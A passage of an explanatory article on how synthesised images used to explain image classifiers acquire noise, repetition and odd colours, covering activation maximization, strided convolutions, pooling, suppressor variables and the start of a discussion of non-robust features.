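# Explaining image classifiers with synthesised images: where the noise and artefacts come from

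## What synthesised explanations are and why their noise matters

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Engineers train it on labelled photographs instead of writing its rules by hand, and the result is a large set of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. One way to find out what the classifier has learned is to use it to compute a new picture, called a synthesised image, and look at what appears in it.

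In *Inceptionism*, a well-known early example from Google, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and gradually adjusted it towards whatever their network would classify as a dumbbell. The resulting images did contain dumbbells, but each had a muscular arm attached. The arm looks like a fault in the picture, but Mordvintsev and colleagues took it to show that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the person lifting it. They guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm.

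They did not test that guess. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, later ran a check that did not depend on synthesised images. They collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts, including "arms", and recorded the numbers these produced inside a network. From these numbers they computed a direction for each concept, then counted how many dumbbell images would get a higher dumbbell score after a small step in that direction. Arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This result only ranks the chosen concepts, and the networks they used may not include the one behind Google's pictures. Still, the arm was very probably something the network had learned.

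Most oddities in synthesised images are harder to place. They include speckle, fine stripes, object parts repeated all over the picture, colours that no photograph has, and blur. An artefact is any visible pattern in a synthesised image that natural images of the class do not have, whatever its cause. (The arm is a borderline case, since plenty of real dumbbell photographs include one.)

### Layers, units and gradients

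A classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network transforms this list in stages called layers, and networks typically had 10 to 30 of them when Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote. They describe the early layers as detecting edges and corners, the middle layers as detecting shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few as detecting whole objects such as buildings.

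Each layer consists of units, which are either single neurons or channels. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. A unit's activation is the number it returns for a given image. The output layer has one unit per class, and that unit's activation is the class's logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe logits as the evidence for each class. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

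Whether a synthesised image is made by maximising a class's logit or its probability affects what it looks like. A class can gain probability because the evidence for its rivals falls, so an image with a high "zebra" probability need not contain much zebra. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising the logit, though they were not sure that this explained the improvement. But an image with a high logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably also have a high one for "impala", so it may not show what is particular to either (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*).

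One more piece of machinery is necessary. For any unit and any image, a computer can work out how much the activation would change if one pixel value rose slightly. For the logit *h* of class *k* and the pixel at position (*a*, *b*) of the image *x*, this is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

and the full set of these derivatives, one for every number in the image, is the gradient with respect to the input image. It amounts to a list of instructions for making the logit larger. Training uses gradients too, but there the engineer changes the network's parameters. To synthesise an image, the researcher leaves the parameters alone and changes the pixels.

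### Searching for an image, or decoding one

Activation maximization is the search for an image that makes a chosen unit's activation as large as possible. Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009. In its plainest form the search begins with a random image and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here *a* is the activation, *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, and ε is a small step size chosen by trial. The search stops after a set number of steps or once the activation is high enough. Without further limits, it usually produces an image that the network classifies confidently but that a person can't recognise as anything. Researchers therefore add a regulariser *R*, a penalty or constraint that keeps the image within chosen limits, and the search maximises *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) instead of *a*(*x*). Mordvintsev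 and colleagues got recognisable objects only after they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. That requirement is an image prior, an assumption about which images are likely.

The prior can also be a network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched among the images that a separately trained generator can produce. The approach is still in use. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a model that arranges compressed image codes by how strongly the images activate a chosen unit. They then move the code of an existing picture towards the high-activation end, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, turns the result into an image. This method avoids a step-by-step search for each image. They apply it to regions of the human visual cortex as well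 as to artificial units.

Decoding starts from a particular photograph. The researcher feeds it to the classifier and passes the activations of one layer to a decoder, a second network trained to turn such activations back into an image. The decoder can only fill in what the layer has discarded with details typical of photographs. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) builds an explanation method on this. It sets each decoded image beside the output of a reference autoencoder, trained only to reproduce images, so that a viewer can see what the decoding itself distorts. A later version, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), reports that even non-experts could use the images to pick out concepts relevant or irrelevant to the classifier.

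A more recent paper in the same family, *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), uses reconstruction quality to measure how much information a network's features preserve. Its example network turns a 224-by-224 image into a block of 14 × 14 × 768 numbers. That is 150,528 numbers, the same as in the input, so any loss of detail comes from how the network processes the image, not from a lack of space.

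Activation maximization produces an image that activates one unit very strongly, without reference to any actual photograph, while decoding reconstructs a particular photograph from what one layer has retained of it. A stripe in an image from activation maximization may therefore be an artefact of the search, and blur in a decoded image may only reflect the decoder's uncertainty.

Two older kinds of explanation avoid synthesis. A saliency map marks the pixels of an existing photograph that mattered most for the classification, often using the gradient described above. It shows where the relevant information is but leaves the viewer to work out what it is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason for the class "young adult", where the relevant feature could be white teeth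 or a smile. Such maps can also mislead. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then asked 50 people to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption had more influence on the network's classification. They were right 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

The other alternative is to pick the images from a dataset that activate a unit most. These are real photographs, so they contain no synthesis noise, and they can show the whole range of things that activate the unit. But if the top image shows a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from it whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. Nguyen and colleagues add that the most informative image may not be in the dataset, and that the usual nine top images may show only one of several things the unit responds to. Synthesis can separate things that always appear together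 in photographs, which is the main reason to tolerate its noise.

### The problem as the 2023 manifesto states it

The manifesto by Longo and colleagues lists 27 open problems in explainable AI, one of which concerns artefacts in synthesised images. They write that it is unclear whether the noise is "due to the synthesis process itself" or belongs to a concept that the model has learned. If it belongs to a learned concept, someone who cleans up the image removes part of the finding and not just a nuisance.

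The two explanations are easy to confuse, as the manifesto's own example shows. It describes a generator that synthesises an image for a neuron, with artefacts that make the image look distorted. The manifesto says this might happen because of shortcomings of the generator, "which means these artefacts must actually be present to activate the neuron strongly". But if the generator is at fault, the artefacts may be unnecessary, because the neuron might respond just as strongly to a clean image that the generator cannot draw.

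The problem has not gone away since. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations of vision models still tend to fail in one of two ways: people cannot interpret them, or they do not reflect how the model behaves. They put the conflict into a formula. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an image *x* among natural images and *s*(*x*) the activation it produces. Suppose the explanation is to be a set of images that reaches a certain average activation while departing as little as possible from natural images. Then the images should follow the distribution

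$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

When β is zero, this is the ordinary distribution of photographs, which gives no information about the unit. As β grows, high activation matters more relative to naturalness. The formula makes this compromise explicit, but someone still has to choose β, and in practice *p* is a trained model with its own faults.

### Where an artefact can come from

The noise and artefacts could come from three sources: the network under study, the search, and the image prior or decoder. The manifesto's question groups the last two together as "the synthesis process", though they are quite different.

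Strange colours in a synthesised image can come from the network rather than the synthesis method. Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs whose red, green and blue channels were in the wrong order. Images synthesised from it had the same wrong colours. A viewer unaware of the mix-up might well have blamed the method. A researcher who corrected the colours by hand would have hidden a bug in the training data.

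Olah and colleagues give a small example of an artefact that comes from the search. To get varied images for one unit, they added a reward for differences between the images, and they warn that this reward can make unrelated things such as eyes appear. The eyes may have no bearing on what the unit responds to.

The third source matters more as the images get more realistic. A generator trained on photographs adds textures and backgrounds of its own, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that it may then be unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues share this concern, but they found that their generator could also produce blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images, which is some evidence that a generator doesn't have to make everything look like a good photograph.

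An artefact often has more than one possible source. For example, images synthesised for "bell pepper" tend to show scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin. Or the search may be responsible, if adding another patch of skin raises the activation more easily than forming a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues raise both possibilities, and we cannot tell from the image alone which is correct.

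### Raising an activation and being used

Finding the source of a pattern doesn't establish whether the pattern raises the unit's activation, or whether the network uses it when classifying natural images. People often treat these as the same question.

Anyone with access to the network can test whether a pattern contributes to the activation by removing it, running the image through again and comparing the activations. High-frequency patterns, which change over a few pixels, often pass this test easily. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) calls the results of an unconstrained pixel search "neural illusions", because they strongly activate the unit and do not occur in natural data. But the network cannot rely on a pattern in that form to classify photographs if the pattern never occurs in them. The pattern may be related to something that does occur in photographs,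 but showing this takes separate evidence.

Zhou and colleagues measure faithfulness by how strongly the images activate the unit. Faithfulness usually has a broader meaning: how well an explanation reflects what the network computes. In one example of the difference, Kim and colleagues altered an image of essentially random noise until a network classified it as a zebra with 100% confidence, then measured which concepts the zebra score was sensitive to. The output was the same as for real zebras, but the pattern of sensitivities was different.

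Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no bird. This suggested that branches were enough to produce the caption, but the generator or the search could also have failed to produce a bird. To check, they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network still reported a bird, which confirmed for a natural scene that branches were enough.

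*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) separates the same two roles as a rule. It uses images reconstructed from a network's internals to find hypotheses, and bases its causal conclusions on measurements in the network itself and on interventions with held-out data.

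## How gradient search over pixels creates noise and repetition

The arithmetic of the search causes much of the noise and repetition in images made by activation maximization, as small worked examples can show.

### The search step by step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks that had learned from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or from 12-by-12 patches of natural images. They looked for the image

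$$x^* = \arg\max_{x:\ \|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

where *a* is the unit's activation and the norm ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The norm has to stay at a fixed value ρ because a unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Multiplying every pixel by ten would multiply that sum by ten, and the search would never end. They drew every starting pixel at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then repeated the gradient step described earlier. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and they stopped once the activation hardly rose any more. The same step size worked best for all the units in a layer. Erhan and colleagues then ran each finished image through the network and found that it mostly activated its own unit and not the others. Some of the images looked a little like digits,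 others like corners or gratings.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to a classifier for photographs, which had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million images. Instead of fixing the norm, they subtracted a penalty from the logit and maximised *h*ₖ(*x*) − λ‖*x*‖². Each step then becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\left(\frac{\partial h_k(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - 2\lambda x_t\right)$$

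The second term pulls every pixel back towards zero in proportion to its value, so no pixel becomes extremely bright or dark. It does not specifically suppress fine patterns, since shuffling an image's pixels would leave the penalty unchanged.

Simonyan and colleagues also started from an image of zeros instead of noise, and added the average training photograph at the end. This helps with one possible explanation of speckle. Without a penalty or rescaling, the final image is the starting image plus all the gradient steps:

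$$x_T = x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Any starting noise that the gradients don't cancel stays in the image. A search that starts from an image of zeros has no such noise. But the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues still describes high-frequency patterns in images from searches with this type of penalty, so leftover starting noise is probably not the main cause. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, reports that the noise appears even after careful tuning, so a badly chosen step size is probably not the main cause either. If the search runs for long enough, some of what the unit detects in real images tends to appear too, but the fine patterns still dominate.

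Researchers continue to use the same search. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi) runs it for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into square patches. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) applies it to combinations of units meant to represent a concept. The images for "car" also contained road and vegetation, which suggests that the combination represented more than cars. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) runs 3,000 steps on a model that predicts brain activity. All three papers add regularisers or similar constraints.

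### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

Most of these networks rely on convolutions. A convolution slides a small block of weights, the kernel, over its input and, at each position, returns the weighted sum of the values under the kernel. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. A stride of 2 halves the width and height. Five such halvings reduce an image 224 pixels wide to a grid 7 cells wide.

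Take a row of seven pixels, a kernel of three weights and a stride of 2. The first output covers pixels 1 to 3, the second covers pixels 3 to 5 and the third covers pixels 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 therefore feed two outputs each, while the others feed only one:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs it feeds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If every weight is 1 and the activation is the sum of the outputs, the gradient equals these counts, so away from the edges it alternates 1, 2, 1, 2. These stripes appear even if the row is a uniform grey. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the gradient is *w*₂ at a pixel that feeds one output and *w*₁ + *w*₃ at a pixel that feeds two. The stripes disappear only if these values are equal, as they are for the weights 1, 2, 1.

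In two dimensions the counts for rows and columns multiply, so the gradient looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A quarter of the pixels get four times the gradient of another quarter, purely because of their position. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) studied this pattern mainly in image generators, which use transposed convolution to enlarge a small grid into a picture. They pointed out that computing the gradient of a convolution involves the same operation. Further strided layers add coarser grids. The second layer's grid repeats every four pixels of the image, and the third's every eight. Odena and colleagues found that stacked layers in generators can cancel each other's patterns but often make them worse.

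When the stride divides the kernel size evenly, each pixel feeds the same number of outputs, but the gradient can still have a grid pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2-by-2 kernel and a stride of 2, where every pixel feeds exactly one output. Three of the kernel's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. The gradient then repeats the kernel across the whole image, with −1 at one pixel in four.

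The opposite extreme is a kernel of a single weight with a stride of 2, which some widely used networks called ResNets contain. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that only a quarter of such a layer's inputs receive any gradient. The paper reconstructs photographs from a network's activations by a similar search over pixels, and the reconstructions contain the resulting noise. It scores each reconstruction by using a second network to compare it with the original photograph. The scores were relatively higher if the second network also had strided convolutions, presumably because it was insensitive to some of the same noise. A network that shrinks its input in a different way is therefore a better choice for checking the quality of a synthesised image.

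Pooling is the other common way to shrink a grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and Simonyan and colleagues show that the gradient then passes only to the position that held it. If a window contains 5, 4.9, 3 and 1, the position with 5 gets the whole gradient and the position with 4.9 gets none. A slight change to the image can switch the gradient from one to the other. The noise is therefore less regular than a grid pattern, and Odena and colleagues suspected that max pooling caused the disorderly part of what they saw.

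*Saliency strikes back* (2023) tested that suspicion in a 50-layer ResNet. The gradients had more power at high frequencies with the network's max pooling than when it was replaced with average pooling, which gives every position in the window an equal share of the gradient. This is good evidence about gradients, but the paper did not measure how much of the noise ends up in a finished synthesised image.

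The search carries patterns in the gradient into the image by adding the gradient to the same pixels hundreds of times. A pixel with a gradient of 4 changes four times as much as one with a gradient of 1. Odena and colleagues illustrated this with DeepDream, the method behind the pictures by Mordvintsev and colleagues. The artefacts were severe when the network stayed at a fixed position over the image, and weaker when they shifted it at every step so that the grid fell on different pixels. They also trained image generators using the gradient of a second network, which learned to tell real images from generated ones. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels if the second network began with a stride of 2, but the pattern was very mild if it began with an ordinary convolution.

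Grid noise reflects a real property of the network, which is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours. The layout of the layers is enough to cause this, whatever the class, so the grid is weak evidence of what the network has learned about zebras. But *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out that the same uneven gradients also affect the weights during training, so a network might learn some of the grid pattern.

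The vision transformer Zhu and Cangelosi used cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same weights to each, which could make the gradient repeat every 16 pixels. They found periodic dots and lines in images synthesised for its first two layers and suggested that these partly reflect the patch grid. They did not separate that effect from textures the network had learned.

Strides and pooling probably don't fully explain the patterns. *Feature Visualization* calls them "an important part" of the explanation and says that its authors don't fully understand why the patterns form. Some fine patterns may instead be related to regularities in real photographs that the classifier has learned to use, which would make them harder to dismiss as noise.

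### Why objects repeat

Many classifiers end by averaging each channel over all positions, and this favours images full of copies. Suppose the last grid has 7 by 7 cells and the channel for "ladybird" returns 10 wherever it detects a ladybird and 0 elsewhere. One ladybird that covers 4 cells gives a pooled score of

$$\frac{4 \times 10}{49} \approx 0.8$$

while ladybirds in all 49 cells give 10. The gradient is the same for every cell, 1/49, so improving an empty corner is worth as much as improving the ladybird that is already there. Nothing in the objective favours a single animal. Max pooling over the whole grid would be different, because one ladybird would already score 10 and a dozen more would add nothing.

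Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a related effect in real photographs. When they ranked pictures by how well each matched a concept, one of their methods put pictures with much larger cars at the top. They attribute this to their measure summing over all positions. They expect max pooling to be unaffected by an object's size but did not test it.

Sometimes the researcher's choice of target also causes repetition. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximise a whole channel rather than a single neuron, so the target is the sum of the responses at every position. A pattern may cover such an image only because the target included every position. Running the search again for a single neuron would show how much of the repetition remains.

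Averaging can't be the only cause of repetition. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used a version of AlexNet, an early classifier whose last three layers combine all positions with separate weights instead of averaging them. Images for that kind of network also contained repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. Nguyen and colleagues explained that each step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and draws pieces of new ones, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. They got far fewer duplicates by first producing a blurred object in the middle and then changing the central pixels more than the edges. The network stayed the same, so many of the duplicates must have depended on how the search ran.

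This makes it risky to read repetition as evidence about what a network has learned. Zhu and Cangelosi found that images synthesised for MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, contained clusters of ladybirds and butterflies, while those for a larger network, InceptionV3, were more coherent. They concluded that MobileNet relies strongly on local features. They may be right, since both networks average over positions at the end and averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the networks also differ in many other ways that affect the gradient. It would be more direct to cut up real photographs of ladybirds, rearrange the pieces and see which network's ladybird score falls less.

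### Several kinds of object in one image

A class often covers things that look nothing alike. The unit for "grocery store" has to respond to rows of fruit and also to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) call these types of input the unit's facets. They attribute muddled images to an objective that doesn't specify a facet, so one area of the picture may develop towards a red pepper while another develops towards a green one. Simonyan and colleagues had already noticed that their images combined different aspects of a class, whereas a real photograph might show only one.

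Nguyen and colleagues separated the facets by changing where the search begins. For each class, they took about 1,300 training images and recorded 4,096 activations per image from a late layer. They reduced these activations to two dimensions and grouped the images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster and started one search from each average. For "bell pepper", this gave separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, with more natural colours than before. For "movie theater", some images showed rows of seats and others showed the front of the building at night.

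The odd colours of the earlier images therefore came at least partly from mixing facets, not from the classifier having learned the wrong colours for peppers. However, the averaged images used as starting points bring in some layout and colour from real photographs, which may account for part of the improvement. *Feature Visualization* describes the success of this approach as limited.

Unexpectedly, the network also assigned some of the grocery-store images a higher confidence for "fig" or "custard apple" than for "grocery store". Nguyen and colleagues link this to the grocery-store training photographs, many of which show rows of a single fruit and could just as well be labelled as that fruit.

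These results seem to conflict with what happens when the search starts from random noise. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and usually got roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports the same tendency for larger networks. One possible explanation is that random images differ little in the features the network detects. None of them contains a shopfront or an apple, so they may all lead the search in the same direction. Agreement between random starts is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to only one kind of thing. Random starts also do not always agree. When Erhan and colleagues moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, the search no longer reached a single best image.

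A single synthesised image can also suggest too narrow an interpretation of a unit. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose image shows eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues synthesised several images that were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit responded mainly to fur texture, and one photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

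But the mixture can also be in the network. Another of their units responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Starting from different images could produce a clean cat and a clean car. Both would accurately show something the unit responds to, but a reader who saw only the cat could wrongly conclude that the unit responds only to cats.

### Activations that no photograph reaches

The set of all possible images includes every photograph, so the highest activation over all images can't be lower than the highest over photographs. It is usually much higher. The first layer shows why, since its units compute weighted sums. Erhan and colleagues note that the best image for such a unit is proportional to its weights *w*. Leaving aside any constant the unit adds, that image has the activation ρ‖*w*‖, while a photograph with the same norm has

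$$\rho\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the photograph and the weights, both treated as long lists of numbers. If cos θ is 0.25, the synthesised image has four times the activation. To match it, the photograph would have to be a copy of the weights. Deeper layers have no formula this simple, but the 49 cells of ladybirds show the same thing. A photograph of one ladybird scores 0.8, and the search can continue towards 10.

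Bladon and Bent measured such a gap in TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts how a person's brain responds to a video. Its predictions are based on the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that would raise the average predicted response of one brain region above that of the rest of the cortex. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, their image scored 0.339. A photograph of a face scored 0.080, a line drawing of a face 0.039 and random noise −0.020. They tried only one photograph, so other faces might score higher, and all of these scores are model predictions, not brain measurements.

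Bladon and Bent ran five searches from different random starts for each region. All the images for the face area contained facial features, such as eyes or the ridge of a nose, though the arrangement varied. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most recognisable face. Bladon and Bent judged this themselves, without independent viewers. The clearest face in their published set was also a replacement for one of the original five results, which complicates the comparison. Their conclusion is still believable, because the objective does not measure whether a person can recognise the image.

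Bladon and Bent recommend choosing an example by eye from several runs instead of taking the one with the highest activation. They don't discuss the drawback that someone who picks the best face from images for a region known to respond to faces will tend to find what they expected. Agreement between runs doesn't establish what the images represent either. For a region that responds to places, all five runs produced similar straight lines, and Bladon and Bent declined to call them buildings or scenes.

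The order of the search also mattered. In one comparison, Bladon and Bent started the search either at full resolution or with a coarse image that they refined in stages. They divided the activation of the face area by the average activation of the other regions they studied. This ratio was 3.59 for the full-resolution start and 13.33 for the coarse start. They attribute the difference to the coarse search settling on the overall structure before it can add fine texture.

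Bladon and Bent also compared searches in colour and greyscale, which bears on the manifesto's suggestion that artefacts "must actually be present" for a strong activation. The colour search reached 0.343 for the face area, and the greyscale search reached 0.339. The colour image had a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. The greyscale image had neither. Bladon and Bent think the texture contributed to the colour image's activation, but they did not remove it and measure again. Even if it did contribute, the greyscale search reached almost the same activation without it.

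## Noise that the classifier responds to

Some of what looks like noise in a synthesised image may be evidence that the classifier uses. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to make its answers more accurate, whether or not a person could see the patterns involved. Two small examples show how this can affect a synthesised image. Both use a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

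### A faint pattern that predicts the class

Suppose every picture is a mixture of two unrelated patterns, a coarse one such as a broad patch of light and a fine one such as thin stripes. Half of the pictures belong to class A and half to class B. On average, the coarse pattern is stronger by 2 in class A, and the fine pattern is stronger by 0.2. Within each class, the two strengths are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 for the coarse pattern and 0.1 for the fine one. The stripes are hard to see because their strength varies so little.

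The most accurate classifier for these pictures gives each pattern a weight equal to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance:

$$w_{\text{coarse}} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5, \qquad w_{\text{fine}} = \frac{0.2}{0.01} = 20$$

| | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 2 | 0.2 |
| Variance within a class | 4 | 0.01 |
| Best weight | 0.5 | 20 |
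| Accuracy when used alone | 69% | 84% |

The fine pattern predicts the class better, because the classes differ by two standard deviations in it and by only one in the coarse pattern. A classifier that uses both patterns is right 87% of the time.

At a fixed norm, the picture with the highest score is proportional to the weights, as it is for a unit in the first layer of a network. The fine pattern's share of the squared norm is

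$$\frac{20^2}{0.5^2 + 20^2} = \frac{400}{400.25} \approx 99.94\%$$

The stripes are part of the exact solution, which involves no random starting noise and no strided layers. A viewer would see nothing else in the image and might well wrongly blame the search. Removing the stripes would leave only the weaker predictor.

The synthesised picture exaggerates the strength of the fine stripes. If the picture's norm is 2, the stripes have a strength of almost 2, about 20 times the standard deviation of their strength in real pictures. Real pictures do contain these stripes, but almost never at this strength.

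### Weights that cancel a disturbance

A classifier can also depend on an input that has no connection to the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurements of brain activity:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here *x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *s* is the signal that differs between the classes and *d* is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. Both inputs get weights of the same size, although *x*₂ contains only the disturbance.

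For example, let *s* be 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and let *d* follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. On its own, *x*₁ gives the right class 69% of the time and *x*₂ does no better than chance, but using both gives the right class every time. The input with the highest score at a fixed norm has *x*₁ and *x*₂ at equal strength with opposite signs, so half of its squared norm comes from *x*₂, which on its own carries no information about the class.

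The useless input can even get the larger weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ only in *x*₁, but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The weighted sum correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for *x*₁ alone.

Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the main subject could be suppressors in photographs. For example, a classifier might correct for lighting by subtracting the background's brightness from an animal's. An image synthesised for that animal could then have an unnaturally dark background, even if the animal is no more common in dark places than in bright ones.

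Removing *x*₂ would not reveal that it is unrelated to the class. Setting *x*₂ to its average of zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%, as might happen if *x*₂ were evidence about the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that two common tests, which remove inputs or shuffle them between examples, can both assign importance to a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts with the same pair of inputs as Haufe and colleagues and notes that the problem also affects common methods of explaining machine learning models.

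Haufe and colleagues use a different calculation that does separate the two inputs. They compute each input's covariance with the classifier's score, which measures how much the input and the score rise and fall together in real data, and call the resulting list of numbers an activation pattern. In the heartbeat example it is proportional to (1, 0), so *x*₂ drops out. For the coarse and fine patterns it is proportional to (2, 0.2). An image made from these numbers would be 99% coarse by squared norm, but some of the fine pattern would remain because it does differ between the classes.

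The weights describe the change to a picture that raises the score most, while the covariances describe how real pictures with high scores differ from those with low scores. Activation maximization follows the weights, or their equivalent in a network. According to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which part of the input produced the output.

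Haufe and colleagues tested the difference in simulations with 64 measurement points on an 8-by-8 grid. A smooth signal made up 10% of the data, a smooth disturbance 60% and noise the rest. The weights of an ordinary classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true layout of the signal. Penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. The activation patterns computed from the same classifiers reached at least 0.96.

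They found a similar contrast in recordings from 59 electrodes on a person's scalp. The weights that extracted particular brain rhythms changed sharply from one electrode to the next, while the activation patterns were much smoother. A single electrical source in the brain could fit each activation pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but could fit the weights with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. Weights can therefore look like noise even when the signal they extract is smooth.

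These examples only partly apply to deep networks. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that the gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, which are the same for every image. A deep network's gradient changes between images, so the search may end at an image that does not correspond to any fixed set of weights. Haufe and colleagues also expect that a nonlinear model's weights can be converted exactly to activation patterns only in very special cases. A deep network may also respond to patterns that neither predict the class nor cancel a disturbance, particularly in images far from anything in its training data.

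The numbers for the coarse and fine patterns are also invented. Only an experiment can show whether real photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The experiment came out of research on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. *Feature Visualization* suggests that the fine patterns in synthesised images are closely related to adversarial examples. Both come from following the gradient with respect to the pixels, but an adversarial attack starts from a photograph and stays close to it.

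Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples work because networks rely on non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the class in real data but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. In their definition, a feature *f* is any number computed from the image, and *y* is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if

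$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

where 𝔼 is the average over real images. It is robust if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] > 0$$

The stripes in the first example meet the first condition and can fail the second. If zero is set halfway between the classes, the coarse pattern averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the fine pattern averages 0.1 and −0.1. An attacker who can change either pattern by 0.2 can lower the coarse pattern's average usefulness from 1 to 0.8 and the fine pattern's from 0.1 to −0.1.

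To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They chose a different target class for each training photograph and used the gradient to change the photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered photograph with the target class, so a picture that a person would call a dog might have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

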